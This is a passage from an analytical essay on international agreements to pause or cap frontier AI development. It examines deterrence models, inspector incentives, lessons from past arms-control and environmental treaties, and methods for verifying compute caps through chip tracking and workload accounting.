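The payoff falls below 1.0 after 18.9 months, when the window is down to 6.9 months, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay for monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If compute grew faster, doubling every three months, the limit would come forward to month 10.9. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme would have the same effect, so a country that disbanded its research teams during a pause would weaken its own deterrent.

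The countries could also make the agreement more valuable by promising to do equal amounts of safety research and verifying that as well. Gan estimates that this would raise R from 2.5 to 2.6 and move the limit to month 25.5.

A pause is harder to sustain between closely matched rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such an agreement could never start at the original price of monitoring, but it could at half that price. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also suggests that the incentives to join an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next one. The difficulty of sustaining a pause between close rivals is politically awkward because they may find equal limits easier to accept.

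Gan shows that the monitored pause can be an equilibrium, but acknowledges that a joint race remains one too. The minimum monitoring is again a poor target, because at a detection probability of 32% the assurance threshold is 100%. At a detection probability of 50%, the threshold would fall to a third. A threshold of 50% would require a detection probability of about 42%, which the countries could sustain only until around month 7. The 18.9 months are therefore an upper limit for two countries that trust each other completely, and countries with ordinary doubts would run out of time much sooner.

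The model's lesson about timing is more reliable than its dates. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the figure for the resources that monitoring uses is also illustrative. The model assumes that inspection findings are always true and that inspections use resources but reveal no military or commercial secrets. In reality, revealing secrets might be the greater drawback. The model also assumes that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, after the pause ends on schedule. If only finishing first mattered, that breakout would have failed even though nobody responded to it.

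### Repetition helps less than in trade

Countries can often enforce trade agreements without an outside authority because they expect to trade for many years. A country that breaks a promise on tariffs gains for a while and then suffers retaliation. Game theorists have shown that players with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs can cooperate in a game that continues indefinitely if they care enough about later rounds. They also need to notice cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that the strength of the players' incentives has an upper limit, which depends on their patience and the precision of the monitoring.

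Unlike in trade, one round in AI could decide everything. Abraham and colleagues include this in a repeated version of their model. In each round, both countries choose a pace, and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving and ending the game. The countries follow a rule called grim trigger, in which both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good.

Ignoring any returns before AGI, a country that cheats gets T if AGI arrives in that round. Otherwise its rival responds and the cheater gets P. The chance that AGI does not arrive in that round therefore plays the same role as the detection probability did earlier. With the shared cost at 1, that chance must be at least 50% for the threat of a response to deter cheating.

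Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year. If a country discovers cheating after one year, there is an 80% chance that AGI has not arrived and the country can still join the race, so the threat of future punishment is strong. After three years of undetected cheating, that chance is 51%, which is just enough to deter it, and after four years it is 41%, which is too low. If AGI instead has a 30% chance of arriving each year, the country must discover cheating within one year, because the chance that it can still join the race falls to 49% after two. The threat therefore weakens as AGI gets closer and eventually fails.

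The real situation is probably worse than the one in this model, where the chance of AGI in each round stays the same however fast the countries go, and acceleration affects only who wins. If cheating also brought AGI sooner, a cheat would be more likely to finish before anyone could respond. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed probability among their simplifications.

What countries earn from AI before AGI arrives can make cooperation easier or harder to sustain. Abraham and colleagues find that it is easier if two cautious countries earn more during this period than two hasty ones. Cautious countries could earn more if haste leads to expensive accidents, but faster development may just as well bring better products and more revenue. Suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, so that the countries can expect nine rounds of earnings first. If racing together earned each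 of them 0.2 more per round than joint restraint, it would bring in an extra 1.8, more than the shared cost of 1. Both would then prefer a joint race to joint restraint, a situation known as deadlock, and no amount of monitoring would deter them.

### Inspectors' incentives and false alarms

The calculations so far assume that inspectors keep inspecting. Inspection games, which model an inspector checking whether another party follows a rule it may want to break, drop that assumption. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal result of such a game as an inspection scheme that induces legal behaviour.

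Avenhaus begins with ticket inspectors in Munich. If every passenger paid, checking tickets would waste money and the transport company would stop. Passengers would then stop paying, and checking would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the company checks just often enough to make passengers indifferent between paying and not paying, and a few passengers always travel without paying. With a fare of 2, a fine of 40 and a cost of 1 per check, the company would check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of passengers would not pay.

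Arms inspectors who can make mistakes are similarly tempted not to inspect when they expect compliance, because inspecting a compliant state can produce only false alarms, which harm both sides. A state that foresees this will sometimes cheat. Avenhaus shows that full compliance is then no longer an equilibrium, but becomes one again if the inspector commits in advance to a given level of strictness and credibly announces it. This favours writing the number and type of inspections into the text of an AI agreement. If governments decided each year whether inspections were still worth the money, several years of clean reports could persuade them to stop.

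A smaller penalty is also enough to deter cheating if the state can't tell when it is being inspected. In another game that Avenhaus describes, a thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to find any violation, and a quicker one takes place earlier in the year. The state's gain from cheating grows with the time it goes undetected. If the quick inspection is always accurate and the state can see it happening, the best time for it is the middle of the year, which leaves the state at most half a year to cheat, before or after it. To deter cheating, the penalty for getting caught must then be at least half the gain from a full year's violation. If the state can't tell whether the quick inspection has already taken place, the penalty need only be about 37% of that gain, because the state never knows when it is safe to start. Remote monitoring of data centres might go unnoticed in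 this way, but a visit by foreign inspectors would not.

False alarms also weaken deterrence directly by making compliance less rewarding. Under the RAND payoffs, if a false accusation leads to a joint race, a 10% chance of one lowers the value of holding back from 6 to 5.9 and raises the required detection probability from 50% to 55%.

An obvious remedy is to wait for a second piece of evidence, but waiting reduces detection too. Suppose that there are two independent checks, each of which catches 70% of cheats and wrongly accuses 10% of innocent countries:

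| Rule for responding | Cheats caught | Innocent countries accused | Detection probability needed | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either check raises an alarm | 91% | 19% | 59.5% | Yes |
| Both checks raise an alarm | 49% | 1% | 50.5% | No |

The cautious rule almost eliminates false accusations, but it no longer deters cheating.

People playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma seem to cooperate at least as often when monitoring produces some false alarms. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) reports an experiment with 206 people at New York University, in which each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round. Some players saw exactly what their partners had done. Others saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time, which were either public (both players saw both signals) or private (each player saw only the signal about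 their partner). In the last four games, players cooperated 46% of the time with perfect information, 58% with noisy public signals and 46% with noisy private ones.

The players managed this by being lenient. The most common cooperative strategies punished a partner at the first sign of cheating when information was perfect, but let a single bad signal pass when signals were noisy. Under the public signals, a strict grim trigger would have kept only 37% of the gains from full cooperation, because a false alarm would soon have ended cooperation. In the version published in 2019, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the damage from noise.

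The same leniency may be too risky for AI rivals. A player who overlooked one round of cheating lost about 30 points in that round but could expect many more rounds in which to recover. In Gan's example, the response window two years into a pause is less than six months, so a government that dismissed the first alarm might not have time to act on a second. The agreement would therefore need a way to resolve an alarm quickly, such as an immediate visit to the suspected site, so that a government would not have to choose between overlooking it and starting a race.

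### Who would answer a breach?

Much of the work on verifying AI agreements does not go beyond detecting violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, does not specify how to respond to a violation or what would make the response a deterrent.

The simplest punishment for cheating is for the victim to start racing again. It needs no permission from an international body, and in both the RAND and Gan examples it is better off racing than holding back. But restarting may be the wrong choice if the race is dangerous enough. In the game of chicken described earlier, a country that discovered its rival's cheating would get 3 (S) if it kept holding back and only 2 (P) if it raced, so the rival, knowing this, would cheat openly.

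This problem arises in Gan when the catastrophe risks from the simulation replace the milder ones assumed in the example. A race from the start of the pause then has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join in, so its threat to restart isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible. The agreement is then sustainable until month 10.4, but nothing enforces it during the first 6.1 months.

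A less dangerous race has the opposite problem. When Gan lowers the risk in a race to 28%, the threat of racing is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the countries would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. In this model, a pause enforced by that threat works only at intermediate levels of danger. Supporters of a pause who stress how deadly a race would be strengthen the case for an agreement, but they also make the threat that enforces it less believable.

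Even a believable threat to restart the race may not last. After one country catches the other cheating, both would still be better off if they both held back than if they both raced. The cheat can apologise, offer better inspections and propose going back to the agreement, and its victim has good reason to accept. If the cheat expects this, the threat of a permanent race deters it much less. Gan's game rules out renegotiation, and the grim trigger in RAND's model assumes that both countries would carry out the punishment.

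Threats to respond without joining a race may be more credible. A victim could sabotage the rival's project, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction envisages. It would deny the rival its gain without building anything dangerous itself, but would risk a military conflict. Other countries could impose sanctions, but each would bear some of the cost and might prefer to leave the job to others. Forfeiting money held in escrow would not depend on the victim's willingness to take risks, but an independent body would still have to decide that a breach had occurred.

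Governments can punish companies more easily than they can punish one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a company will comply with a rule when compliance costs less than the detection probability multiplied by the sum of the fine and its other losses. In its example, an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those it examines. A given fault then has a 32% chance of being found in one annual audit and a 69% chance over three. The company in the earlier example would gain 20 by racing and risk losing 10, so holding back costs it 10. One audit would deter it if the fine and other losses totaled more than about 31, and three audits would deter it if they totaled more than about 15.

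Three audits take three years, though. A fault in data protection is still worth correcting after that long, but a company that has trained a forbidden model may already have won the race. The fine also has to be one the company can pay. But a law can fine every company that races, even if they all do, so it need not leave an assurance problem behind, unlike the threat to restart a race.

But the government has to be willing to enforce the law. If it is competing with another country, it may not want to cripple its own leading developer, and the developer knows that. An agreement between the United States and China that relied on each to police its own companies would therefore have to deter the governments as well. *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover how either country could check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

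## What do past treaties show about reassurance and enforcement?

States have kept many treaties even when they ran little risk of punishment for breaking them. This could mean that many governments are willing to comply and need only reassurance that others will too, or that governments mostly sign treaties they have no reason to break. Arms control also shows how reassurance can fail between willing parties, because an inspection that proves a government's compliance may also reveal its military weaknesses to a rival.

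### Good behaviour or easy promises?

Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume in *On Compliance* that states generally intend to keep their treaties. Reconsidering every commitment takes time and money, so officials follow an agreed rule unless something important changes. Governments also spend years fitting a treaty to their interests before they sign it, and most accept that it then binds them.

When a state breaks a rule, Chayes and Chayes usually expect an innocent cause, such as ambiguous treaty text or a lack of means to comply. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide, for example, has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, and it may not have the officials or money to do so. This approach, which its critics call the managerial school, therefore favours clearer rules, technical help and consultation over punishment.

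One of Chayes and Chayes's examples of ambiguity could easily recur with AI. In the 1980s, the United States was testing technology for a space-based missile defence, although a treaty banned tests of "components" of such a system. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against its own classified rules, and approved devices that, for instance, had too little power to work as components. No Soviet lawyer had seen the rules, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. An AI company that decided privately whether its training run fell under a cap would be asking its rivals for the same kind of trust.

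Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They defend their assumption as useful to people who design treaties, but do not claim to have proved it. As evidence, they cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two centuries of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised serious doubt about compliance.

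Keohane's count could also mean that the United States rarely made inconvenient commitments. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, make this objection to the whole managerial school. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras play just as accurately after losing most of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, so we can learn little from a high rate of compliance unless we know how difficult the treaties were to comply with.

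Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries with 100% tariffs, the threat of a two-period trade war is enough to protect a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of an endless trade war could not protect a cut of more than about 37%.

These historical examples fit this pattern fairly well. SALT II, an American-Soviet agreement of 1979, required little enforcement, but it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. As trade agreements became deeper, their enforcement became stronger. Under the old world trade rules, members authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, authorises retaliation automatically unless its members unanimously object.

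Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers went on discharging at least three times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and nearly all owners installed them despite the expense and the lost cargo space. Inspectors could see the tanks in port, which supports the managerial school's belief in transparency. But ports could also detain a ship without them, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because ships became easier to check and easier to punish at the same time, we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

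Chayes and Chayes also argue, in a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, that a high chance of discovery deters deliberate cheating even without sanctions. Downs and colleagues reply that discovery matters because of the reaction it provokes. The RAND example partly reconciles these views. Someone still has to respond to the cheating, but a rival can remove the cheater's advantage simply by racing again, without any formal sanction.

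We cannot tell from an AI agreement's depth alone whether it would need enforcement. Two governments may race without an agreement in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, so a pause would be equally deep in both. But it would need punishments only in the prisoner's dilemma, where each government is tempted to cheat, and Downs and colleagues limit their claim to games with that temptation. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and political transitions have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

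### When inspection is itself a threat

Governments could reduce the fear of cheating by allowing inspections, so that fear does not fully explain why they so rarely limit their weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections may reveal too much. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. Arms control therefore needs enough transparency to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned.

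In their model, government B promises not to arm and government A monitors it. If B cheats, its secret effort has a probability λ of succeeding in each period, and A finds out for certain once it succeeds. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability d. Leaving out the discounting of later periods, B keeps its promise if

[λ + d(1 − λ)]V ≥ λM − k,

where V is what the deal is worth to B, M is B's gain from acquiring the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what B expects to lose through discovery, and the right side is what it expects to gain by cheating.

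Suppose that V is 10, M is 50 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, A must detect at least 33% of failed attempts. If the chance is 20%, A must detect at least 87.5%. Suppose also that any access good enough to detect more than 60% would reveal so much that A would rather attack than keep the deal. A deal is then possible when the chance of success is 10%, with any level of monitoring between 33% and 60%, but impossible when it is 20%, even though both governments would gain from one.

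The model implies that two governments, A and B, could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of B's cheating at once and could respond as well as it could have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by agreeing. This reasoning is weaker for an AI pause, because A would have stopped its own work too and might respond more slowly than if it had never agreed.

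A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether B was complying could avoid the conflict between transparency and security. But A would have to trust it to report violations, and B would have to trust it to keep out A's spies.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. It had good reason to worry about spies. To be certain the programmes had stopped, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which hid weapons programmes but also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

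American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. But refusing inspectors is weak evidence of cheating, because a government may also refuse out of fear. Iraq was hardly a willing party, though, since it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. This casts some doubt on Coe and Vaynman's claim that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections if they had posed no danger to it.

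Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its construction without inspections. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak. Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen, which might have convinced France that Britain could not keep its promise to help against Germany.

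Coe and Vaynman treat the naval limits as a success for outside monitoring, but Downs and colleagues describe violations by both the United States and Japan. Two American aircraft carriers each exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons. Japan cheated systematically, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Domestic politics kept the American government from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected. Outside monitoring may have been good enough to rule out a secret fleet, Britain's main concern, but not to stop smaller violations.

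The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same conflict between transparency and security. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but an agreement became possible in 1972, once each side could count missiles in fixed silos by satellite. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they were on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place, then realised it could not safely accept such inspections itself.

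Negotiators solved the problem by making inspections narrower. Each side would monitor one missile factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their military's secrecy was protecting waste and incompetence more than Soviet power. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987.

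According to Coe and Vaynman, the three arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That share makes the cases important, but it doesn't show how often fear of inspection, rather than some other obstacle, has prevented an agreement.

Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements between states since 1713. In *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that political upheaval can help rivals reach a deal. A government that is sure its rival would cheat sees no point in negotiating. A new leader or a domestic crisis on the other side may make it less sure, and it may then risk a deal with strict monitoring. In late 1986, Soviet advisers tried to interpret Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, and in September 1987 American officials argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks this uncertainty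 probably made the INF Treaty possible.

A less suspicious government can reach its assurance threshold with weaker inspections, which gives some support to her argument. A change of leadership in Washington or Beijing might therefore make an AI agreement possible before anyone knew whether the new leader was more cooperative.

### Why some technologies are harder to control

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the security publication War on the Rocks, uses work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain how technology affects the prospects for a deal. Their two main concepts are distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a close look exposes many unrelated secrets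 if the technology is widely used.

Governments can often cope with one of these difficulties. Navies are large and full of secrets, but battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships. Uranium enrichment looks much the same whether it is for power stations or bombs, but it happens in a few isolated plants, where inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Biotechnology combines both difficulties. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. The superpowers faced both difficulties in space, where a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Their talks on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly between 1978 and 1989.

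AI looks like a poor candidate on both counts, because the same chips serve civilian and military purposes and AI is spreading through armies and economies. Daley places the large chip clusters used for frontier training somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Outsiders can see the buildings, power and cooling that these clusters need, but a single cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

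### Three treaties compared

Three treaties show that the same mix of reassurance and enforcement can work very differently. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which cut their long-range nuclear forces. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

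| Treaty | Gain from cheating | Ways to detect it | Possible response | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | Small unless the cheating was massive | Declarations, inspections and satellites | Withdrawal and rearmament | No known massive violation |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A weapon that rivals had given up | National intelligence only | Complaint to the UN Security Council | A huge secret Soviet programme |
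| Montreal Protocol | Cheap CFCs while others paid for substitutes | National reports and measurements of the air | Trade restrictions | Nearly complete phase-out |

START I cut missiles and bombers by about 30% and warheads by about 40%. Each side declared the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other checked the declarations through inspections and satellites (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Inspectors visited only declared sites, while intelligence agencies looked for hidden ones.

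It is hard to say which problem START I solved. The Soviet Union collapsed a few months after signing, and Downs and colleagues point out that nobody can know what it would have built without the treaty. Both sides also kept thousands of warheads, so hiding a few more would have gained them little. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because the first few weapons matter most. A pause in frontier AI would be closer to a limit of zero if one secret training run could put a country ahead.

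The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles. Twenty-six years after it took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. American monitoring seems to have detected the violation, but that did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States eventually withdrew.

The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, and any complaint would go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the convention required little of it. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme, hiding part of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

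The Soviet Union seems to have behaved as an unwilling government would, racing while its rival held back. But Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he visited their former sites in 1991. If Soviet leaders believed this too, inspecting the United States might have removed one of their reasons for cheating. Inspections alone would not have been enough if the leaders wanted the weapons anyway.

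States have since tried and failed to add inspections to the convention. Daley attributes this partly to disputes over commercial secrets, research on defences against biological weapons, and export controls, which the nature of biotechnology made harder to resolve.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with a different temptation, which was to keep using CFCs while benefiting from other countries' decisions to stop. The protocol therefore restricted its members' trade in CFCs with countries outside it. An outsider loses little when only a few countries have joined, but it loses much of its market when most have, so a country that would otherwise have stayed out may want to join if enough others do. The restrictions thus changed an enforcement problem into something closer to an assurance problem. The protocol also provided reassurance, since it would not take effect until at least 11 countries accounting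 for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

Downs and colleagues nevertheless consider the Montreal Protocol shallow, because most of the cuts came before it was ratified and producers were already prepared to make them. Their objection applies better to the original goal of halving CFC use than to the full phase-out that members agreed to in 1990. Members rarely applied the trade restrictions, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it wasn't needed.

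Cheating on the Montreal Protocol came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. The ozone layer could tolerate a delay of several years in detecting cheating, but an AI pause probably could not. In Gan's example, the victim of a breach has at most 12 months to respond.

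### What carries over to AI

Baker finds some encouragement in the nuclear record because the strongest widely used systems for verifying limits on nuclear forces, the spread of nuclear weapons, and nuclear tests have had no known major failures. Earlier versions did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use civilian nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors at first focused on sites that countries declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to declared ones, and other governments discovered how far it had got only after defeating Iraq in 1991.

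States then drafted an Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors investigate undeclared sites. The agency still relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. An AI inspectorate that counted chips only in declared data centres would be open to the same kind of cheating as the early IAEA.

The stronger system's clean record is also limited evidence that it works. Baker calls its ability to find secret facilities nearly untested, because Iran is the only known case of a country pursuing weapons while under it. A government that plans to build a bomb can decline to sign the Additional Protocol, so the clean record may partly reflect which countries signed.

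Baker argues that the main difficulties of verifying rules on large AI training runs would be no worse than those that governments overcame in nuclear arms control, if two conditions are met. Engineers would have to find secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments would have to set up a limited system early and make it easy to extend. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under a later treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.

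The strong nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Starting small would also give rivals in AI a chance to build trust, as in Kydd's model. But the IAEA took decades to reach its present form, and its greatest improvement came only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. Baker also expects governments to accept lower verification costs for AI than for nuclear weapons until they take AI's dangers more seriously.

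Daley is more worried about the differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Some nuclear agreements rested on parity and on each side's continuing ability to destroy the other, whereas an AI race could end in a lasting monopoly. A country that expected to win that monopoly would have little reason to accept monitoring that gave its rival time to catch up, however well the monitoring protected its secrets.

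The prospect of monopoly makes both enforcement and assurance harder. It increases the gain from racing alone, so deterring an unwilling government takes a greater chance of detection or a heavier penalty. It also makes being left behind worse, so a willing government needs more confidence in its rival before it will hold back. A country that discovered cheating on START I would still have had thousands of warheads to defend itself, but one that discovered that its rival had already built a superintelligence might have no useful response. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a lead in AI would be hard to keep, the nuclear comparison is more reassuring.

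Daley points out that better analysis by AI could detect more violations, but could also find evidence about a laboratory's methods or a country's military capacity in harmless-looking records of chip use. A government therefore has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data it shares today. If it shares less, its rival becomes less certain that it is complying and asks for more access, which makes the first government more fearful.

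Technical improvements in verification can't settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963, when instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where inspections were unnecessary, but left underground testing legal.

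## Can limits on computing power be verified well enough?

Using methods that need little new technology, inspectors could plausibly verify a compute cap well enough to reassure a willing government that already partly trusts its rival. But they could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, which might be enough to tempt an unwilling government to cheat. The cap would also become less effective every year, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations.

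### What a cap counts

Most proposed caps limit the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train one model. A cap can also limit the speed of a cluster (a group of chips that work together) or the number of chips that a party may hold without monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which specify numbers. The strictest, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It would also monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. The two loosest proposals would allow runs of up to 10^27 operations, a thousand times as many, but limit a cluster's speed to that of roughly 10,000 or 100,000 H100s.

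An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, clusters of different sizes would reach the various caps after these times:

| H100s in the cluster | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
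| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A limit on operations does little unless inspectors know what the chips were doing, since a million H100s could reach even the loosest cap in a month of unobserved use. A limit on cluster size helps by making large runs slow. A party that could secretly use only 10,000 chips would need more than nine months for a run of 10^26 operations, which gives its rival time to notice.

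Caps focus on computing power because the other ingredients of AI are harder to monitor. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, and a researcher can work out a forbidden method while employed to work on a permitted one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity is easy to measure but has so many other uses that accounting for it would be more intrusive than accounting for chips. AI chips have few other uses, and very few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors. Three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

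### Following the chips

To verify a cap, inspectors have to check that declared training runs happened as described and obeyed the limit, that declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. Baker and colleagues observe that a cheater will try to evade whichever check is weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, the chance of detecting a violation is about 30%, slightly below the 32% needed for deterrence in Gan's example.

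Verification starts with finding the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for suspicious buildings. Each country would declare its AI data centres. Inspectors would then count the chips, check the identities of a random sample and install cameras to make sure that none left. They could also track new chips from the factory, which is easier because fewer than 20 plants make them. The paper estimates that a chip register and inspections could start within a year if governments really wanted them.

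The chips already in use are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, but perhaps a million would remain unexplained. A chip's location can also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

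Chips could eventually report their own locations. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its answers would show roughly how far it was from each one. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, so a government that extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Current chips may not protect their keys well enough against the best state hackers, and *Mechanisms* estimates that a secure version will take at least two years.

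### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they can use compute accounting to check how the owner uses them. A data centre's operator keeps a register of its workloads, and inspectors confirm enough of them to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. To confirm a workload, they repeat randomly chosen parts of it on other chips and see whether the results match.

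Even a small share of unexplained work can involve a lot of computing power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre by computing power, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. If inspectors accounted for 95% of its work, the other 5% would equal about 55,000 H100s. In 13 hours, those chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, and in less than two months they could reach 10^26. Baker and colleagues therefore think external sensors, which have substantial margins of error, would best suit the early years of an agreement, when a little undeclared computing matters less.

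Repeating a workload also requires the operator's code and data, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, so the two sides would need a data centre that both could trust. In one design, the inspecting side supplies and runs the chips, while the inspected side guards the building and controls what information leaves it. Each side would still have to worry that the other, or a supplier, had hidden flaws in the equipment.

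Restricting communication between chips could let inspectors avoid looking at code. *Mechanisms* describes pods of, say, 128 chips that exchange data quickly with each other but slowly with everything outside. Such a pod could answer users' written questions, but it would share updates too slowly to join a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring in person and with cameras. The restriction might also block permitted services that handle images or video, and training methods that need less communication could defeat it. Measurements of power use alone are even easier to evade. A developer might disguise training as ordinary use by running it 20% slower, and a determined state would readily accept that delay.

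A chip could in principle also keep a tamper-proof log of its own work, which would give inspectors the clearest view. But commercial chips have a poor security record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Hardware flaws are often impossible to repair after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

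### Looking for hidden sites

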